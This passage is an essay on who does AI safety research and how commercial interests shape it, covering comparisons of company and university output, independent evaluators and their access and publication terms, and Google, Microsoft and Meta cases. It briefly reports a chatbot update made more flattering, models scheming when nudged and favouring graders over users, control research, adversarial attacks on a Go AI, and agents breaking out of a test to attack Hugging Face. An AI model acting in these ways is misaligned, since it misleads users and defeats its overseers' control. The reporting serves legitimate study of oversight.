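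Publishing research on a problem also doesn't guarantee that a company will check for it. In 2023, Anthropic researchers and others studied chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The AI Disclosures Project quotes OpenAI's later admission that it had no specific deployment tests for this behaviour.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

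Ahmed and colleagues found companies doing relatively less than universities, and Strauss and colleagues found them doing relatively more. Both can be right, mainly because they counted different kinds of research. Consider a company and a university that each publish 100 AI papers:

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safety testing | 10 | 4 |
| Ethics, bias and social effects | 2 | 6 |
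| Everything else | 88 | 90 |
| Share on ethics, bias and social effects | 2% | 6% |
| Share on all safety and reliability | 12% | 10% |

The university does three times as much as the company if we count only ethics, bias and social effects, but the company is slightly ahead if we also count alignment and testing. Ahmed and colleagues trained their program on papers from conferences that focus on ethics and fairness, so it probably classified many alignment papers as conventional AI. They cite the preprint of Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an example of substantial company research, but they count only peer-reviewed papers. Strauss and colleagues included preprints and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

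The choice of firms matters almost as much. Google and Microsoft wrote 88% of the company papers in the newer comparison, and they are two of the three firms that Ahmed and colleagues found to be on a par with elite universities. The older comparison also includes many firms that hold AI patents but don't build leading models. A manufacturer that patents a way to detect machine faults may have little reason to publish on ethics or alignment, and including such firms lowers the industry average.

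The two studies also cover different years. Ahmed and colleagues cover 2010 to 2022, when most AI systems did one narrow task, such as recognising faces or recommending films. Strauss and colleagues cover only generative AI, from 2020 to March 2025. Companies had a much stronger reason to work on alignment once they were selling chatbots that could say almost anything to millions of people. The January 2026 count of safety titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is newer, but it doesn't include universities.

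Neither comparison separates basic research from applied research, so the 16% and 12% can't tell us which group does more basic safety research.

### Unpublished research

Companies have more reason to keep some subjects private than others, so including unpublished work could change the comparison of topics as well as the totals. Delaney and colleagues think robustness may be less neglected than its 13% share suggests, and that companies might not publish research on honesty if it also makes their models more useful.

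Research on deployed systems may be the hardest to see from outside. A company can compare two versions of a chatbot on millions of customers, find that one gives worse medical advice and withdraw it without writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model describing its abilities and risks, which sometimes include tests of whether the model can manipulate people. Some of the apparent neglect of deployment may therefore reflect research that companies did but didn't publish as papers. Outsiders can't check or learn from results that remain unpublished.

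A fall in publications is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Google published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may be holding research back to stay competitive. But their data also show notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have Google's reasons for secrecy. The database may have been slow to add recent papers. Secrecy could still explain why Google's fall was steeper, but testing that would require knowing how much research its staff completed and never released.

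## What do independent organisations study, and how far do they depend on the firms?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let small teams from other organisations work inside their offices and examine unreleased models and internal tests. This is one way for outsiders to learn about research that a company hasn't published. Most of the teams come from independent organisations, which belong to neither an AI developer nor a university. They can choose questions that a company would rather avoid, but they often need the company's models, records and permission to answer them.

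### Five research agendas

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can do without help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. Its best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Over six years this length doubled about every seven months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in 21 months. METR's newer figures show faster growth since 2024.

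METR also ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, which its *Why donate?* lists among its main work. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their usual tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect now. But the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them. A company that sells coding tools has little reason to pay for a trial like this one.

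Apollo Research, based in London, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In December 2024 it tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, according to its *Scheming research*. Because of this nudging, the experiment measured whether the models could scheme rather than whether they tend to.

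Apollo Research's newer work studies models' tendencies. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for a project at OpenAI: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A company that trains models to score well may be slow to investigate whether the scoring encourages unwanted behaviour.

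Redwood Research, in Berkeley, is best known for its work on control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes an early project that used GPT-4 as a stand-in for such a model and tested safeguards against it. Here firms followed an independent organisation, since control later became half of Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment. Redwood's *Sitemap* for 2025 also lists essays on being honest with AI systems and on cooperating with unaligned ones. Product teams have little use for research on such questions as whether a developer should keep its promises to a model it doesn't trust.

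FAR.AI, also in Berkeley, studies whether very capable systems can withstand deliberate attacks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere trained an opponent for KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any person. The opponent learned to lead KataGo into a particular kind of blunder and won more than 97% of their games, although it loses to human amateurs. FAR.AI later tested several defences and found new attacks that beat each one. The researchers needed no company's permission, since anyone can download KataGo.

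The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent much of its history on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. It now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and some of its researchers study how governments could verify compliance. The head of a frontier AI company may call for a slower pace, as Amodei has, but the company is unlikely to pay for detailed plans to stop its main business.

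### Where the money comes from

These five organisations have relied mostly on philanthropy. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits, but it now refuses donations from anyone employed by a frontier AI company. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher on its website, so it has some reason to look for dangers that monitoring would catch.

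Much of the philanthropic money also came from the technology industry. Schmidt Sciences, which funds METR, gives away part of the fortune of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Another METR funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of Redwood and draws mostly on the wealth of a co-founder of Facebook. These donations don't give Google, Anthropic or Meta a say in what an organisation publishes. But a donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if an evaluator's report led to a ban on the company's next model, and a careful evaluator would disclose that connection.

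The evidence on university research is more systematic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and uses their acknowledgements to identify who funded each one. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. The true figure for companies is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and may not mention free computing or data.

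The best-known result is that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These percentages exaggerate the difference. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, where the h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from those five years have at least h citations each. If one group has 100 papers, another has 1,000, and every paper has exactly 50 citations, both groups have an h5-index of 50, but 50% of the first group counts as highly cited and only 5% of the second.

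Industry-funded papers were by far the smallest group, with 4,801 papers against 25,190 with other funding, so this method favours them. The median number of citations, a fairer comparison, was 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. Industry-funded papers therefore tend to be cited more, but the funding explains little of the variation between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance. For an ordinary correlation, the share of variance explained is the correlation squared, or about 2%.

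The paper's title also claims that industry-funded research is more insular, but the evidence for this is weak. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups. Industry-funded papers did cite slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers.

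In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that money could change what researchers study or conclude, an effect that citations can't show. They found that more than half of the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s paid for research to look responsible, influence which questions scientists asked, and find academics who would speak in its favour. The comparison is about methods of influence, so it does not depend on AI being as harmful as cigarettes.

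Meredith Whittaker took the argument further in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She compared the companies' influence on research to the American military's influence on science during the Cold War, and stressed that academics need the companies' computers and data even when they receive no grant.

The tobacco comparison has limits. Tobacco companies paid for doubt about a harm that their own scientists had recognised, as their internal documents later proved. Nobody has produced similar documents about grants for AI safety, and some of the most alarming public statements about AI come from the people who run the companies. Still, a funder can influence a field by paying for some questions and not others. A better test for bias, used in medicine, is to compare studies of similar products with and without the manufacturer's money. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network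 that assesses medical evidence, found that industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A similar comparison of AI safety evaluations would be more informative than another count of grants.

### Access to models and records

An organisation that refuses a company's money may still accept its services. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run developers' models without charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and, in three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR could probably buy much of what it needs with its $71 million, but it would still depend on developers for access to models they don't sell.

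Evaluators need the developer's consent to test unreleased models. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see private information about how the company monitored AI internally. METR wanted to assess whether AI agents could start operating inside a developer without its permission, which an outsider can't judge from the public version of a chatbot.

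Investigators who visit a company may still not get complete records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, investigated. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on site, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

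In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Withholding customer data protects privacy but prevents METR from using this access to study how Claude affects the people who talk to it, one of the subjects that companies and universities publish least about.

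OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI behaviour, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

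Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer might well keep quiet about a problem her managers preferred to ignore. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

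### The right to publish

Companies can also limit what evaluators tell the public. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that is only embarrassing.

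The private negotiations were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

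Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in technology, but in a safety assessment they may prevent the evaluator from publishing its evidence.

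The talks with Anthropic ended fairly well for METR. Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Under the earlier terms, disclosed by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Other evaluators still have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

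OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal between evaluators:

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
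| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
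| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model but catch it in the released one, the public would read only about the success. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so people with authority over the company would know about the failure. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the work, but it covers the computing costs.

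*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know how bad the missing information was.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of its scope. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

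Evaluators may also hold back without anyone telling them to. METR and Redwood edited the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, though they said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions of private information. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this, and the admission is better evidence of dependence than any contract, because rewording a contract wouldn't remove the worry.

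Google, Microsoft and Meta appear to have published less detail about outside evaluators' rights than the two companies that people criticise most for their terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Google and Meta took part, but Microsoft didn't. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google has called for audits of frontier models under government supervision, but a policy proposal doesn't give any evaluator access to Gemini.

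### Movement of staff

Independent organisations and companies recruit from the same small group of people. In mid-September 2026, two researchers announced that they had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety work. One of them, Josh Engels, who had co-written the MIT paper on whether sparse autoencoders are useful, had left three weeks earlier to join METR. Raj reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* that Engels had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He described a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years and thought AI systems were becoming less aligned. At METR he planned to study how training produces misalignment and whether current safety measures are good enough.

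Bilal Chughtai announced he was resigning at about the same time. According to DNA India (2026), he feared humanity could be running out of time to avoid a catastrophe, and he wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open. His next job would be to help more people work on the problem.

Neither man accused Google of suppressing his research, so their departures are not evidence that it did. Both had seen the work from inside and thought it inadequate given the danger. Their view deserves to be taken seriously, but many of their colleagues saw the same work and stayed. METR benefits from such moves because a former DeepMind researcher knows how a large developer trains and tests its models.

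Many experts have moved to the firms. Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left universities in 2026 for Google DeepMind or Anthropic's research institute, and a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI. He puts the median salaries of American professors in philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and says that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much. Access to the technology may attract them even more than the money. Hashim compares them to regulators who take jobs in the industry they used to police.

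Figures on movement in both directions are lacking. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research in which 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry, but the figure leaves out those who moved back and doesn't separate safety researchers from the rest. METR's difficulty hiring gives some indication of the balance. Barnes once wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruiting, given what AI companies were offering. METR has since raised far more money, but she says it still can't hire enough researchers.

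A shortage of evaluators makes the other kinds of dependence worse. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against serving two companies at once would force it to divide its staff. A company can also try to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

### Government institutes, pooled funds and public computing

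Governments can fund research that no company would pay for, and they can require access, which charities cannot do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on some very basic questions. One, described in AISI's *Learning Theory*, is how the training process determines what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, since a model can do well on its training task and still act unsafely elsewhere. An answer would help every developer, so each has a reason to let someone else pay for the research.

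In June 2026, the US government told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly until officials had approved access customer by customer. No independent organisation has that power, but Hashim points out that the officials had no settled standard for deciding whether a model was safe. A government institute depends on politicians instead of companies. The head of the American institute, CAISI, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

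Pooled funds are meant to keep an evaluator's income from depending on the company it evaluates. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for outside researchers. No single company can cancel a grant because it dislikes the findings, but the companies can decide together not to put in more money. Most evaluations don't yet work this way. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

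Evaluators have also tried to set common terms. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September 2026 calling for broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for disclosing the conditions of an evaluation. Transluce will use it for its report on OpenAI. If enough evaluators refused to work without such terms, a company couldn't choose the most obliging one, though a large consulting firm that hadn't signed could still take the contract.

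Public computing helps most with research on models that anyone can download. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a shared national AI research resource in January 2024, and Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025. A university group could use either to repeat an interpretability experiment that it couldn't otherwise afford. The American pilot still depends partly on the industry, because its resources include donations of $20 million in cloud computing credits from Microsoft and $30 million in technology from Nvidia.

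More computers won't give researchers a company's unreleased models or its customers' conversations. The European Union has tried to solve the second problem for social media by law. Its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, and the company can't refuse merely because the results might embarrass it. A similar rule for chatbots would let a university study their effects on users without first negotiating with the company that sells them.

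## When do commercial interests redirect, delay or end the research?

Researchers at an AI company can often study models and data that outsiders can't get, but the company can stop them from publishing their findings, give them other work or close their team. Most of what the public knows about such decisions comes from leaked emails, recordings and anonymous interviews, so the record is best for firms whose employees talk to journalists. The record also covers responsible AI much better than basic safety research.

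Three mechanisms are easy to confuse:

- Suppression: a firm blocks or softens a finding because it makes the firm look bad.
- Commercial secrecy: a firm holds back a finding because rivals could use it.
- A change of budget: a firm cuts or reassigns researchers because it wants to spend the money or computing power on something else.

Asking what a firm would have done with a different result helps identify its motive. If it withheld a study that it would have published with a flattering result, it suppressed the finding. A firm protecting commercial secrets has the most reason to withhold good results, since a method that works is worth more to a rival than one that fails. A firm that only wants to save money will cut a team whatever the team has found.

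### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

In June 2020, Google added a step to its review of scientific papers, according to three employees. Reviewers already checked for problems such as trade secrets. The new step required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on dozens of listed topics, including face analysis, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and interviews, describes three papers whose authors had to present Google's technology less negatively.

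One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation and increase political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The published version instead says that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. In another paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

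The remaining paper showed that language models can repeat personal details and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In February 2021 one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about the changes that Google's lawyers had required. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that "concerns" became "considerations" and "dangers" became "risks". The lawyers also removed references to Google's technology and the finding that some of the leaked text was copyrighted. Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

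That is a reasonable explanation for removing "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not for removing "concerns". Google still published the main technical result, and its researchers later tested VaultGemma for the same kind of memorisation. Other scientists could build on the work, but readers learned less about what it meant for Google.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three papers Reuters counted would be at most 1.5% of those, but Reuters could count only the cases it heard about, and nobody can count the studies researchers decided not to propose because they expected trouble. Dean told staff in February 2021 that Google's review of papers "is and was confusing", and Google promised a clearer procedure by the middle of the year, with no extra checks for most papers.

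### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a survey of the risks of large language models. Bender gave a draft to MIT Technology Review, which reported on it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft covered the energy used in training, biases in datasets too large for anyone to check, research effort that could have gone to other approaches, and fluent text that misleads people. Google already used a large language model in its search engine.

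*Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reports that both sides agree Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. They disagree about why, and about how she came to leave in December 2020. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both Dean's account and an email by Gebru. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting to write, and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comments. She said her managers then ordered her to retract it and at first would not tell her what was wrong with it.

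Gebru replied with conditions for staying at Google and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company refused them. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing changed. Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean's criticism of the paper was partly right. He later said it cited an environmental figure that was wrong by a factor of close to 100. A 2019 study had estimated that one way of designing a language model, which took an unusual amount of computing, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers including Dean later put the true amount at 3.2 tonnes. But a wrong number is normally a reason to ask for a correction. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on reducing models' costs and measuring their bias, though it argued that this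 work wasn't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. According to Dean, someone at Google had approved the paper for submission before he and a colleague decided against it. An academic conference then accepted the paper.

The order to withdraw therefore looks more like suppression than quality control, although no published document proves the motive. Gebru's departure is harder to classify, because her conditions and her email gave Google other grounds for ending her employment.

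Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after an investigation that began a month earlier. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reports Google's explanation that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. She had also used Twitter to criticise Google's conduct, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Many firms would dismiss someone for taking colleagues' private data, so her case is weak evidence of suppression by itself. However, her lawyer said Google had ordered her to remove her name from the paper, and the published version lists a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors.

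### Google's publication rules since 2023

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told his staff at a meeting that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. He complained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading Google's papers. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the *Washington Post*, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* excerpts the *Post*'s report. The rule was meant to protect a commercial lead, and it applied whether or not the research reflected well on Google.

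Taken literally, such a rule would be a serious problem for basic safety research, because an explanation of why models deceive people may never become a product. Google must have made exceptions, since it released the Gemma Scope autoencoders the following year.

Other firms also became more secretive. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying the company's earlier openness was "wrong" because AI would become too powerful to share. In the same interview, he said that competition was, for the moment, a stronger reason for secrecy than safety. By February 2024, Meta was the only leading company that still published freely, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Anthropic said that it would publish all its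 safety research but hold back findings about capabilities. But Delaney and colleagues found no clear boundary between the two, so Anthropic has to decide which findings count as safety.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the changes as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers said it had become harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained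 committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

These rules make it hard to tell secrecy from suppression. A reviewer can delay a paper because it describes a useful technique or because it embarrasses the Gemini team, and the authors may never learn which reason mattered. A six-month delay also matters more for a test of a current chatbot than for a theorem, because the developer may have replaced the tested model by the time the paper appears.

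Nolan's article of August 2026 still describes the 2025 rules and mentions no relaxation. Google doesn't publish its full internal procedure, so outsiders can't tell how often it delays a safety paper. The July 2026 summary from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team shows that the team continues to publish. However, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reported complaints from the company's safety researchers about getting permission to publish.

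Secrecy may have made it harder for Google DeepMind to keep its scientists. Nolan reports that, according to the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But employees also mentioned low morale and better pay elsewhere, and a quarter of recent leavers went to Anthropic, which keeps its own capabilities research private, so a wish to publish can't be the main reason for every departure.

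Some employment contracts also restrict what researchers can say after they leave. In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over its military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a former colleague, published a similar clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also stopped applying the clause to new employees after they leave, but hasn't changed existing contracts. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public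 About Risks*.

British law overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. A researcher with a test result showing that a model endangers people would have a better claim to protection than one who thinks the company is moving too fast. One employee believed that the clause would frighten people even if Google couldn't enforce it. That matters for research because a former employee may be the only person willing to explain why a paper was never published.

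### The closed teams at Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the last positions on its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who broke the story that month, reported that the team had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft reduced it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording Schiffer and Newton obtained, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said the team's work would continue inside product teams.

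Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. That office and the FATE research group survived, so Microsoft did not abandon the subject. The team had also warned that an image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and its members complained that Microsoft began testing the tool without adopting their proposals. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns. The team's criticism may have made it less popular with executives, but the recording suggests that Microsoft's main concern was speed.

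Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as *The Information* first reported. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. A year earlier, it had closed a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people and given a similar assurance.

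Microsoft and Meta each closed a team whose members had time to consider a product's effects without also having to finish the product. Neither team mainly did basic research, so the closures didn't end a long scientific programme.

### What happened to FAIR

Meta's cuts in October 2025 affected basic research more directly. The company eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division, including jobs at FAIR, its long-term research lab, and on product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, which trains its largest models and employs many of its expensive recent recruits, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. People familiar with the division called it bloated and said that FAIR and more product-oriented groups competed for computing power. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster.

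Meta wasn't short of money. A day earlier, it had announced a $27 billion deal to finance a data centre, and it expected total expenses of $114 billion to $118 billion for the year. If each of the 600 employees cost Meta a million dollars a year, cutting them all would have saved about 0.5% of those expenses. The cuts probably had a larger effect by freeing computing power and concentrating control over research under Wang.

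Yann LeCun announced his departure in November. The cuts may have influenced him, but he also wanted to build a different kind of AI at his own company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was investing heavily in them. *The Information* had also reported that he was unhappy about a new requirement that FAIR's papers undergo extra review. Meta had been an exception to the industry's secrecy in early 2024, but by the end of 2025 its best-known lab had fewer jobs and tighter control over its papers.

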